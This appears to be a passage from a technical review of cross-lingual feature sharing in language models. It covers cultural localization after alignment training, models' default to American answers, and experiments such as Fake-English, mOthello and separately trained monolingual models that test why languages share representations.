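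They represent a concept by all its uses. For "xīnkǔ le", this means running many sentences that contain the phrase through a model and recording the phrase's vector in each. They call the resulting set of points a usage cloud. On their account, the four uses of "xīnkǔ le" occupy different regions of its cloud, while the cloud for "good job" has no matching regions.

A translation then corresponds to a map τ that takes points in the Mandarin cloud to points in the English one. Hsieh and Lian set two conditions for a faithful map. The center of the Mandarin cloud, μ_A, has to land near the center of the English cloud, μ_B:

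|τ(μ_A) − μ_B| < ε

The map also has to preserve which uses are closest to which. Comparing each use's rank among its neighbors before and after the map, the average change must be small:

average of |rank before − rank after| < δ

The tolerances ε and δ set how much error is acceptable. Two concepts are "unalignable" if no map meets both conditions.

Most translation tests check something like the first condition. If the reference translation of "xīnkǔ le" is always "good job", a model that doesn't distinguish between the phrase's uses gets full marks. This seems to be a real weakness, and measures of feature overlap share it.

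The impossibility claim depends on which maps are allowed. Suppose the four Mandarin uses lie on a line at 0 (manager), 1 (colleague), 3 (customer) and 8 (ironic), so their average is 3. If the average for "good job" is 20, adding 17 to every point moves the uses to 17, 18, 20 and 25. Their average is now 20 and the distances between them are unchanged, so this map meets both conditions. The same method works for any two concepts, even unrelated ones such as "xīnkǔ le" and "refrigerator".

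Avoiding this requires every point to land on an actual use of the English phrase. Hsieh and Lian's definition describes a map from one cloud into the other, but their second condition compares the Mandarin cloud only with its own image. Suppose "good job" has only two uses, a sincere one at 19 and an ironic one at 21. The three sincere Mandarin uses would then all map to 19, which would erase the differences between manager, colleague and customer, and the ironic one would map to 21. The four mapped points would average 19.5, which is 0.5 away from the English center.

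Whether this counts as a failure depends on the tolerances ε and δ. The first condition holds if ε is 1 but not if ε is 0.1, and the second depends on δ in the same way. Small enough tolerances would make nearly every pair of words unalignable, including "dog" and "perro", while large enough ones would make every pair alignable. A fair way to choose them would be to measure pairs that translators agree are equivalent, then check whether "xīnkǔ le" and "good job" align much less closely.

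The result also depends on which English phrase is chosen. "Thank you for your hard work" suits the manager, "thanks" suits the customer, and a sarcastic "nice going" could cover the ironic use. If the English cloud included all of these, a map could keep the four uses apart. A failure to align "xīnkǔ le" with "good job" therefore wouldn't prove that English can't express it.

Hsieh and Lian accept that the result depends on the encoder, so two models may give different sets of unalignable concepts. They consider this useful for diagnosing a particular model. That is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with their claim that unalignability is a structural property of certain concepts. An encoder that failed to distinguish the four uses of "xīnkǔ le" would make the phrase look easy to align.

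The illustration of "xīnkǔ le" uses synthetic points, and its real cloud has not yet been measured. The synthetic Mandarin cloud is structured and the English one is flat, so the illustration assumes the difference that an experiment would need to find. "Good job" can also be ironic, for example after someone drops a plate, so its real cloud may have more structure than the illustration shows. The results from Yami and FLORES-200 concern whole languages and can't show whether any particular concept is unalignable.

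A good place to start would be the proposal to compare classical and modern uses of the Mandarin word 情 (qíng), which now means feeling or affection but in classical texts centered on the facts of a situation. This would keep the language and encoder the same, though the encoder may be worse at reading classical Chinese. Another proposal is to translate the uses of a phrase into a second language and back, then check whether their relative distances have changed. If all four uses of "xīnkǔ le" became "good job", the return translation would have little information to distinguish them.

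More training data might solve some of these problems, but Hsieh and Lian say their evidence doesn't settle whether it would. More text won't give "good job" every use of "xīnkǔ le" unless English speakers start using it that way. But more examples of Mandarin conversations could help a model tell a customer from a manager and choose a suitable English phrase for each. The translations would then improve even though the two clouds still didn't match.

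## Questions whose right answer depends on the culture

A model should name Paris as the capital of France in every language, but the emergency number it gives should depend on the country, because Spain uses 112 while Mexico and the United States use 911. The usual time to leave work and a typical breakfast also vary by culture. A model that shares too much between languages can give everyone the same answer to these questions.

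A model can still share facts across languages. Spain's emergency number is 112 whatever language the question is in, so the model loses nothing by storing this once. But when a question doesn't name a country, the one the model assumes should vary with the language, which is often the only clue. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tests whether making a model's representations of different languages more similar makes it less able to use that clue.

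### The transfer-localization plane

Han and colleagues gave each alignment method two scores:

transfer = accuracy on universal questions after alignment − accuracy before

localization = accuracy on local questions after alignment − accuracy before

The researchers plotted transfer on the vertical axis and localization on the horizontal axis. A method in the upper right improves both universal and local answers, while one in the upper left improves universal answers but makes local ones worse, which the researchers call cultural erasure. Here "erasure" means only a loss of the ability to give answers that suit the language of the question. Other researchers use the term differently. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) reviewed nine papers and found that they were not always specific about whose power erasure reinforces, and over whom.

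The universal questions came from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The local ones came from *BLEnD* (2024), for which native speakers wrote questions about everyday life in their own countries. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) reproduces one of these, about a common snack for preschool children in West Java. The choices are toast, candy, mashed potato rice and jelly, and the correct answer is jelly. Han and colleagues removed the place names from the local questions, so the model had to infer the place from the language. They used Spanish for Spain, Indonesian for Indonesia, Korean for South Korea, Greek for Greece, Chinese for China and Arabic for Algeria.

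They applied four methods to the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. English steering involves no training. It computes the average difference between the vectors for English questions and those for their translations, then adds twice that difference at layer 20. Instruction tuning trains the model on 6,000 English requests and replies, together with their translations. MidAlign alternates this training with a sentence-alignment objective at layer 24, much like the one Veitsman and colleagues used on XLM-R. Cross-lingual optimization (CLO) trains the model to prefer replies in the language of the question, so that it can use its English abilities when writing in other languages.

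The table gives average accuracy over the six languages, in percent, with the change from the original model in brackets:

| | Universal questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.86 | 47.64 |
| English steering | 59.14 (+0.28) | 47.04 (−0.60) |
| Instruction tuning | 59.74 (+0.88) | 46.90 (−0.74) |
| CLO | 60.79 (+1.93) | 44.28 (−3.36) |
| MidAlign | 61.18 (+2.32) | 44.95 (−2.69) |

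In Korean, for example, CLO raised universal accuracy by 1.59 percentage points, from 58.19% to 59.78%, and lowered local accuracy by 3.21 points, from 52.17% to 48.96%. That is about 223 more correct answers out of 14,042 universal questions and about 682 fewer out of 21,239 local ones.

Local accuracy fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of method and language and stayed the same in the other. The average losses of less than a point are weak evidence, because the roughly 20,000 local items in each language seem to be many versions of about 500 questions. The losses from CLO and MidAlign are more convincing, but their cause is less certain. The researchers trained both with a learning rate ten times that of instruction tuning, so the extra damage may come partly from larger changes to the model. But general damage should also have lowered universal accuracy, and universal accuracy rose.

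About 40% of the local questions included the American or British answer as a wrong option. After training with any of the three methods, the model chose that option more often when the question was in a language other than English, as one would expect from too much sharing.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong default

If a model answers a Korean question with an American custom, its training data may not have covered the Korean custom, or it may not have connected what it learned from Korean text to the features its languages share. It may also have learned both customs and default to the American one. Naming the country in the question helps distinguish these explanations, because the model can give the right answer only if it has some access to it.

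In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual color there. They call this difference the explicit-implicit localization gap. They measured it by taking accuracy in English when the question named the country and subtracting accuracy in the local language when it didn't. The gap was above 10 percentage points in most of the seven models they tested.

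The better answers came from English questions, so the local knowledge was not confined to the local language. But the formula compares questions that differ in both language and context, so a model that reads Bengali badly will show a gap even if its defaults are sensible. That may partly explain the largest gap, 68 points for an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in Bengali.

The researchers also tried steering Gemma 2 9B toward the local culture, using the average difference between the vectors for questions with a country and those for questions without one. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer over an American one, where guessing would give 50%:

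| | No country | Steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100.0% |
| Personal names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| AI-written culture questions | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

An unsuitable default explains some of the errors, but probably fewer than the results for cities and names suggest. Once a question mentions Russia, the model can answer it just by picking "Sergey" over "George" as the more Russian name. CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge, is closer to the question about pumpkins, and naming the country added 11 points on that test.

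Activation patching gives more direct evidence of a default that the model can override. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the model a question with the options "(1) George, (2) Sergey", to which it would normally answer 1. They then copied in a vector from a version that named the country and labeled the options A and B. In a range of middle layers, this tended to make the model write "2", rather than the "B" expected if the vector carried the finished answer. The vector seems to have carried information about the culture, which the model then applied to the options in the original question. A vector from a translated question that did not name the country had the same effect, but more weakly.

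Steering also helped with the local questions that Han and colleagues used. At layer 28, it raised the original model's average accuracy from 47.64% to 55.27%, a gain that must have come from information already in the model. Accuracy rose by 12.7 points for South Korea but only 2.4 for Algeria. Perhaps the model learned a good deal about South Korea that it fails to use without steering, but much less about everyday life in Algeria. The Algerian vector could also be a poor one.

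Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently destroys some local knowledge, because the aligned models still scored below the original model when both were steered. The figures for CLO allow another interpretation. Steering at layer 28 raised its local accuracy by 7.58 points and the original model's by 7.63, so the gap hardly changed. Since a single vector helped both models about equally, the result is little evidence about why CLO was behind. A better test would be to put the country names back into the questions. If CLO then matched the original model, it would have lost only the tendency to use a question's language as a clue to the country.

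### How often models default to the United States

The best evidence about defaults in ordinary use comes from Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*. They asked 32 models 44 questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in 12 languages, without naming a country. Their measure of bias is

bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share of local answers that match the US answer

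The second term allows for cases where the US answer is also right locally. For example, the paper gives the drinking age in Indonesia as 21, the same as in the United States, so "21" in reply to an Indonesian question is not a sign of bias. Outside English, the US answer was also right locally 26% of the time but appeared in 50% of responses, so the average bias was 0.24.

Only 6.5% of responses replaced the local answer with the American one. Another 8.7% gave an answer that matched the American one but was also valid in some countries where the language is spoken, such as 911 in Spanish. The largest group, 17.5%, gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which hardly erases the local answer. For example, when a Korean speaker asks for "my" telephone country code, a list that includes the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan is a reasonable reply.

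Instruction tuning raised models' measured bias toward the United States, but tuned models also listed more answers, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.95. Listing more answers can raise the bias score by itself, since a model that listed the answer for every country would get the highest possible score. Still, Mor-Lan and colleagues found that the extra answers favored the United States.

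They also repeated the questions with the country named. Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their errors. This is consistent with a US default that is hard to override, but the share could also rise because better models make fewer errors of other kinds.

If local knowledge were available mainly through the local language, asking in that language should help, but the evidence is mixed. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which it did. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared prompts about seven countries and found almost the same average cultural sensitivity in the local language (47.48%) as in English (47.54%). Local-language prompts did slightly better for Spain, France and Germany, while English prompts did slightly better for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, possibly because much of the detailed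 writing about non-European societies is in English. The differences are small and cover only seven countries, but they make it unlikely that models generally store local knowledge separately for each language.

Sharing across languages can help even with local questions. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) used a model's own answers in several languages to find reliable cultural knowledge and transfer it to languages where the model was weaker. This significantly improved the model's BLEnD results in English, though scores could fall in low-resource languages.

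### Different layers for universal and local answers

Han and colleagues found that English steering improved universal answers most at layer 20, while steering toward the local culture worked best at layer 28. Local steering raised accuracy on local questions by only 1.1 points at layer 20, compared with 7.6 at layer 28, where universal accuracy also rose slightly. Using English steering at layer 20 and local steering at layer 28 gave 59.39% on universal questions and 55.44% on local ones, both higher than the original model's scores.

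The evidence for layer 20 is weaker because English steering raised universal accuracy by only 0.28 points even there. The layer where steering works best is also not necessarily where the model stores the knowledge. By layer 28, the model may already have retrieved several possible answers from shared features, and the steering vector may help it choose between them. This would fit the patching results, in which the copied vector affected which option the model chose without supplying the option's label.

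The researchers also projected the model's vectors onto two dimensions. The vectors for universal questions in different languages began to merge in the middle layers, while those for local questions stayed apart until later, even after alignment training. They take this as further evidence that the model handles the two kinds of knowledge differently. But the universal questions are translations of each other, while the local questions differ from country to country, so the local vectors would be further apart even if the model shared as many features across languages as it could.

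### An objection from consistency training

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, found much less damage. They trained three models to answer factual and commonsense questions consistently across languages. The most reliable method, direct consistency optimization, teaches a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language. Using this method to train on all the languages together raised a consistency score for factual questions by 13 to 20 points.

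They then tested the models on GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about geography and customs. On questions whose right answers differ between English and Chinese, one model's accuracy in Chinese rose from 56.0% to 56.5% after this training. On questions whose right answers differ between English and Persian, its accuracy in Persian rose from 15.8% to 17.5%. Results varied more on open-ended BLEnD questions, where the largest drop outside English was 4.28 points.

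GeoMLAMA is too small to rule out losses like those from CLO. The comparison used 100 questions for Chinese and 60 for Persian, so a three-point difference is only two or three questions. The training also had little effect on how consistently the models answered these questions, so it may have preserved local answers mainly because it changed little about how the models handled them. Similarly, a better tokenizer can improve alignment without changing transfer.

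Qi and colleagues suggest that training on universal questions has little effect on local ones because the models already represent them differently. A simple classifier could use the models' vectors to separate the two kinds. But with at most 125 questions and vectors of thousands of numbers, such a classifier can separate almost any two groups, so the result means little unless the classifier also works on new questions. Word vectors from outside the models could separate them too, and the researchers caution that the difference may lie in the questions' wording.

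Both sets of results could be right. Han and colleagues trained on general conversations, which could change how a model responds to almost anything, while Qi and colleagues trained on narrow quizzes. So sharing probably doesn't always make local answers worse, and the effect depends on the training.

### One language, many countries

All these tests use language as a proxy for culture, but it is a poor one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Researchers use language anyway because every question is written in one, while few mention a country.

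The proxy may have distorted the scores in the alignment experiment. Spanish and Arabic had the lowest local accuracy before alignment, at about 40% and 39%. An answer to an Arabic question could be right for Egypt and still count as wrong, because the answer key was Algerian. Some of the apparent erasure in these languages could be a switch from one Arab or Hispanic country's answer to another's. The problem is smaller for Korean and Greek, where CLO still lowered local accuracy by more than three points.

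Models also favor some countries over others that share the same language. Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each country's share of a model's matching answers by its share of the correct answers, so a score of 1 is neutral. In Spanish, Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. On average, a country with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher. A Honduran who asks in Spanish may therefore get a Mexican answer even if the model doesn't default to American ones.

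Prompting a model in a society's own language can also make it exaggerate differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that prompts in local languages made models distinguish more strongly between societies, but not consistently more accurately.

The wording of a question sometimes narrows down which culture it is about. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) notes that a car is usually "coche" in Spain but "carro" in much of Latin America. Veselovsky and colleagues found that adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the localization gap. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) extends BLEnD to Egyptian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic and to Ecuadorian Spanish, so researchers could now test whether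 alignment makes models less sensitive to differences within a language.

When the wording doesn't indicate a country, the best reply may be to ask which one the person means or to give several answers. Current tests tend to penalize both replies. A multiple-choice question allows only one answer, and a list that includes the United States raises a model's bias score. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions that did not mention a country, and Veselovsky and colleagues counted these refusals as failures to give a valid answer.

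## What the failures show about how sharing arises

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the next token well, not for sharing features between languages. Researchers have proposed four main reasons why models share features anyway: languages have some tokens in common, models have limited capacity, training text includes translations and mixed-language passages, and people everywhere use words in similar ways. More than one of these could be true, but they don't all predict the same failures.

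### Four explanations

The shared-token explanation is that languages share features because they share tokens, which have the same starting vector in every language. "Paris", "2024" and the comma are the same tokens in English and French, so training on French text changes vectors that the model also uses for English. The explanation also assumes that a token's vector constrains how the model represents the words around it. If "capital" and "capitale" both help to predict "Paris", representing them alike improves the model's predictions. If this explanation is right, sharing should mostly disappear when one language changes to a script that has no tokens in common with the other. It should also weaken when a tokenizer splits words into fragments, because "ar" can occur in two languages without meaning the same thing in both. Loanwords should matter more than the amount of text, and a concept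 with no counterpart in the other language should have shared features only if one language borrows the other's word for it.

The capacity explanation has three premises: a model has too few parameters to represent every language separately and well, one shared feature for smallness uses less capacity than twenty language-specific ones, and training tends to find the solution that uses capacity best. If so, a language with little training text should rely heavily on existing features, because a separate set would hardly reduce the total prediction error, though the model might neglect the language altogether for the same reason. A new script should require new features only near the input and output. If a word is split into several tokens, the model should use shared features for it after combining them. It should also use shared features for a rare concept like "sobremesa" (conversation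 at the table after a meal). A larger model has more capacity, so it should share less.

The bilingual-text explanation is that sharing arises from documents that contain a translation or switch between languages. After an English description of an apartment in Toronto, the French version is much easier to predict if the model can connect the two languages. This connection is then assumed to carry over to text in a single language. If this is right, a language with few translations should share few features with other languages, even if it has plenty of text. A new script should not prevent sharing if enough documents connect it to a familiar one. Words split into many tokens should be harder to match with their translations, and an untranslatable word should become linked to the explanations that writers put next to it.

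The similar-usage explanation starts from the fact that a model learns what a word means from the words around it. People who write about drought also write about rain, crops and hunger, whatever their language, so the relations between words are similar across languages. A model should therefore be able to share features across scripts and without translations if it has enough text to learn how people use the words. Fragmented words should join the shared features late. A word without a counterpart in the other language should lie between several of that language's words and match a good description of itself. The explanation also assumes that a model will represent two similar sets of relations with the same features. This doesn't follow from the rest of the explanation, and many of the experiments are relevant to it.

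| | Shared tokens | Limited capacity | Bilingual text | Similar usage | Evidence from the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little training text | Depends more on loanwords than on amount of text | Heavy reuse of existing features, or neglect | Weak sharing if translations are few | Weak sharing until there is enough text | Weak features; languages with little text resemble each other |
| Changed script | Sharing mostly disappears | Sharing survives in the middle layers | Survives if documents connect the scripts | Survives if both scripts have enough text | High overlap in Serbian; poor understanding of romanized Urdu |
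| Words in many tokens | Weaker sharing | Sharing after the model rebuilds the word | Harder to match words | Sharing after the model rebuilds the word | Better tokenizers bring alignment forward |
| No counterpart | Sharing only for borrowed words | Combination of shared features | Link to nearby explanations | Weak match to any one word, good match to a description | Weak matches to single words; descriptions untested |
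| Larger model | No clear change | Less sharing | No clear change | More sharing | More sharing in Claude and in Gemma on Serbian |

The results for script and model size are the most useful for telling the explanations apart. Serbian sentences activate many of the same features in both alphabets, which counts against shared tokens as the explanation, and larger models share more, which counts against the simple version of the capacity argument. Results for fragmented words do little to separate the explanations, since all four allow for weaker or later sharing. Languages with very little text don't separate bilingual text from similar usage either. Both explanations predict poor sharing for these languages, which usually have few translations too. Researchers have built artificial languages to separate causes that occur together in real ones.

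### Copies of English

Much of the early work was on multilingual BERT, an encoder trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages without labels showing which sentences were translations. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tested how much the model's transfer between languages depended on shared tokens. The researchers also used a BERT trained only on English to recognize names in other languages. This English-only model did worse as token overlap fell and scored near zero when the languages used different scripts, so shared tokens can produce superficial transfer even in a model trained on one language.

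To remove the overlap, K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created "Fake-English" by adding a large constant to the code number of every character in English Wikipedia. This preserved the grammar and content but left no characters in common with any other language. They then trained bilingual models, fine-tuned them on a task in English or Fake-English and tested them in a different language. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would give about 33%, removing the overlap lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian and from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi.

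This manipulation probably removed more than common tokens. It also turned Spanish phrases in English articles into fake characters, so they no longer matched the Spanish text. Most passages that could have connected the two languages must have disappeared, yet transfer still occurred.

Word order mattered much more. When K and colleagues shuffled the words heavily during training, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. When they replaced the text with random words that matched the original only in word frequency, accuracy fell to between 34% and 36%. But shuffling also makes each language harder to learn, so part of the loss may be unrelated to sharing.

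Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, found a cleaner test. They trained very small BERT models on a simplified English New Testament and a Fake-English copy, and scored how often a model's vectors matched a word or sentence with its copy. The score runs from 0 to 1 and averages results from two layers:

| Change to the original setup | Multilinguality score |
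|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No random replacement of hidden words | 0.68 |
| Separate special markers for each language | 0.66 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| All three of these | 0.12 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Much larger model and all three | 0.00 |
| Different text in each language | 0.25 |
| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |

Reversing every Fake-English sentence almost eliminated the matching, although the model predicted new text about as well as before, so poor learning can't explain the loss. In a larger test with real languages, reversing German lowered its accuracy from 57% to 41% and left Hindi's unchanged. But no real language is English backwards. These models also learn a separate vector for each position in a sentence, so the first word of an English sentence has to match a Fake-English word whose position depends on the sentence's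 length. Dufter and Schütze suggest that encoding the distance between words might help, and many newer models do this.

The results with separate markers and positions help explain why K and colleagues could remove all the ordinary vocabulary overlap with so little harm to performance. Their models' languages still shared position vectors and markers, such as the one for a hidden word. These could link two languages as shared words might.

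The evidence on capacity is mixed. Dufter and Schütze proposed that BERT shares features across languages because it has to use its parameters efficiently, and their much larger model did have a lower score. But in the deeper layer it matched sentences as well as the small model did (0.97), and its score was lower because it matched single words less well. Extra size lowered the score far more when each language also had its own position vectors, from 0.30 to 0.01. So spare capacity may let a model separate languages that have few links. The larger model also had a different learning rate, which might account for some of the difference.

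K and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer less. As their 12-layer models grew from 4 million to 283 million parameters, the gap in accuracy between Fake-English and Russian shrank from 18.9 points to 14.2. It should have grown if the capacity argument were right. The gap also shrank with depth when the number of parameters stayed about the same, from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24.

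They also compared ordinary tokens with single characters, an extreme form of fragmentation. Spanish accuracy fell from 74.9% to 66.6%, but Fake-English accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 73.7%, so the gap grew by only two points. It grew by 1.5 points for Hindi and 0.2 for Russian. Fragmentation made the models worse overall but did little extra harm to transfer, which fits the tokenizer experiments in newer models.

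### Unequal amounts of text

BERT fills in hidden words, whereas most current models predict the next token. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues tested copies of English in next-token models with 85 million parameters, excluding the token vectors (*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, 2024). Each passage appeared in only one copy, so the data contained no translations.

They measured what a language gains from the other with token efficiency:

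efficiency = (tokens a single-language model needs for the same performance) / (tokens the model saw in that language)

A value of 2 means the second language helped as much as doubling the text, and a value below 1 means it did harm. The figures below are for the second language, the rarer one in the unequal split.

| Split of the text | Two copies of English | English and French, no common tokens | English and French, common tokens |
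|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 90% and 10% | 2.08 | 1.05 | 1.27 |

The result for equal copies is strong evidence that similar usage doesn't fully explain sharing. The two languages had identical grammar and usage, yet the model learned less than it would have from one of them alone. The vectors for a word and its copy had an average cosine of only 0.02. With a 90–10 split, that cosine rose to 0.28. The changes to the model from training on a sentence and from training on its copy also became more similar, with their cosine rising from 0.07 to 0.53.

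A dominant language may therefore help a model share features across languages, perhaps because the rarer copy can use features that already exist. But Schäfer and colleagues didn't find higher alignment with an unequal split of English and French, and the benefit to French faded with longer training. Sharing doesn't require a dominant language, as the model trained without English showed. Having so little text can also exclude a real language from sharing, as it did for the Arabic prompt about men and women.

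Efficiency rose to about 1.7 with ten equal copies. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity may have to share more when it learns more languages, as the capacity argument predicts. However, each copy had a fifth as much text as it would with two equal copies, and a language with little text has more to gain from others. Keeping the text per language fixed would separate the two causes. Results from different model sizes don't show which cause is responsible. With a 90–10 split, both smaller and larger models benefited more than the 85-million-parameter one, and limited capacity could explain the greater benefit only in the smaller models.

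### A board game in several languages

Othello is a game played with black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) turns it into a set of artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the moves. A model reads the moves of a game in one language and predicts a legal next move in that language. All the languages describe the same game with the same rules, so usage is as similar across them as it can be.

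To test for sharing, the researchers trained a small network to read the state of the board from the model's activity in one language, then applied it to another. It identified about 97% of the squares correctly in the language it was trained on, but only 53% in the other. Accuracy within a single language was about that low before the model's first layer, where each vector represented a single move, so the two languages had practically no board representation in common.

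Adding two tokens shared between the languages raised accuracy to 97%. When one language split some moves into several tokens, two shared tokens raised accuracy only from 47% to 73%, and it took four to reach 97%. Splitting moves seems to have made the languages harder to connect, but not impossible. Even four shared tokens create frequent overlap, because a full game uses nearly every square, so each token appears in almost every game, much as commas appear in most text.

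In models trained on 20 languages with no tokens in common, some groups of languages became aligned while others stayed apart. Pressure to save capacity might explain the alignment, but it was evidently not enough to align all 20.

Even when two languages were aligned, further training in one didn't improve predictions in the other, and could make them worse. Cross-lingual transfer appeared when the researchers gave both languages the same output tokens. A model can therefore represent the board the same way in both languages but turn that representation into moves separately for each, so improving one language's output doesn't improve the other's. This is also a plausible reason for the poor transfer in the tokenizer experiments, though natural languages have no obvious equivalent of a common next move.

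### Models that never met another language

Separately trained models provide the best evidence for similar usage. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were each trained on only one language. Most belong to Goldfish, a family of small models with the same design but separate vocabularies and training text. The researchers found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training text.

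Two such models have no reason to use the same directions for anything, so comparing their vectors directly is useless. Zhou and colleagues instead used a measure called CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y hold the vectors for the same sentences in the two models. HSIC is high when pairs of sentences that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. CKA is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated or uniformly stretched version of the other. Across 36 language pairs, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 after the researchers shuffled the sentences.

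Related languages matched more closely, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Distance in grammar was the best predictor, with a correlation of −0.64. CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The researchers also report closer matches in larger models, but the larger models in this family were trained on more text. Five independently developed models of about a billion parameters averaged 0.71, slightly less than the small models, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

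Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, which are usually low-resource languages, also matched English well with 1,000 megabytes of text each. In the middle layer they scored 0.80 to 0.84, against 0.24 to 0.41 for shuffled sentences. A different language family or script therefore doesn't prevent a model from arranging meanings similarly when it has enough text.

Zhou and colleagues next looked for a rotation W that would turn one model's vectors into the other's:

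minimize |XW − Y|², with WᵀW = I

The condition on W prevents it from changing lengths or angles. The researchers fitted W on roughly 4,000 translated sentences per pair and tested it on about 1,000 others. The nearest vector belonged to the right translation in 0.2% of cases without the rotation and 88.7% with it.

They also used the rotation for activation patching between models. In a sentence about capitals, they rotated the English model's vector for one country and substituted it for the German model's vector for another country. This made the first country's capital more likely in 85% of cases. In the other four languages, the figure was at least 66%, compared with about 50% for random vectors. This shows that the rotated vector carries usable information, but a more likely answer is not always the model's top choice. The researchers also chose the best starting layer for each language,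 which would raise the results somewhat.

In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) found a weaker match between English, French and Chinese BERT models. After a rotation, the average correlation between the models on sentences from *The Little Prince* was 0.115. The correlation rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. They fitted each rotation on only 825 sentences, which may have made the match look worse than it is. English and French were again the closest pair.

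### Being mappable and being shared

These results show that a rotation can map one language's vectors onto another's, which is weaker than saying that the languages use the same features. Suppose a single model represents four words with two numbers each:

| English | | French | |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | soleil | (0, 1) |
| moon | (0.8, 0.6) | lune | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The two words have a cosine of 0.8 in both languages, and a quarter turn maps each English word exactly onto its translation, so CKA would be 1. But "sun" and "soleil" have a cosine of 0, and a feature in the direction (1, 0) would be active on "sun" and inactive on "soleil". If the model learned something new about that feature from English text, it couldn't apply it to French.

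Claude's features pass a stricter test, since the swaps from English prompts into French and Chinese ones worked without any rotation. The equal copies of English look more like the sun and moon example. The two copies presumably had similar internal arrangements because they were the same language, but the model represented them in different directions.

Models can also transfer well between languages even when they share features only partially. K and colleagues' models judged whether one sentence followed from another with 78.5% accuracy in Fake-English and 70.9% in Spanish. When one sentence was in Fake-English and the other in Spanish, accuracy fell to around 60%. The models could apply what they had learned within either language but were much worse at comparing meanings across the two.

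Similar usage therefore explains why sharing is possible, but something must still cause a model to represent two languages in the same directions. In models that predict the next token, training on equal copies of English or on the Othello languages was not enough. BERT did share features across languages without shared vocabulary or bilingual passages, perhaps because of its markers and position vectors. But GPT-2-style models, including the Othello models, normally use the same position vectors for all their input too, so the difference may come from the training task. Comparing the two kinds of model on the same artificial languages would help test this.

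### Adding and removing translations

Translations in the training data are an obvious candidate for what connects the languages. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by removing bilingual documents from web text in English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the text was bilingual. Of that, 14% was translations, 72% was code-switching (text that mixes languages without translating) and the rest was unrelated fragments. They trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on the full text, on the text without the bilingual documents, and on the text with only the translations or only the code-switching put back.

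Removing the bilingual documents cut translation scores by more than half. The average BLEU score across the six translation directions was 22.3 with the full text, 10.3 without bilingual documents, 21.2 with translations restored and 13.8 with code-switching restored. (Shao and colleagues report averages 0.5 to 1.4 points lower for the last three.) But removing the documents lowered cross-lingual question answering scores by only about 10% and changed scores for understanding and reasoning by at most 4%.

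Shao and colleagues conclude that the models lost the match between individual words across languages but kept most of the match between sentences. In one example, a model translated "kids" as the German word for "family". Scores for translating into English also fell sharply, so difficulty writing the other language can't fully explain the loss. Some of it may come from the task, since a model trained without translations may not have learned how closely to follow the original.

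The result is strong evidence that translations aren't necessary for sentence-level sharing between these languages. Shared tokens could still be a cause, because all four languages use the Latin alphabet and the models had one tokenizer for each pair. The filter also classified whole sentences, so single foreign words could remain. Code-switching seems more useful than the averages indicate, because it added 3 to 8 points in each direction for French and Spanish but did almost nothing for German.

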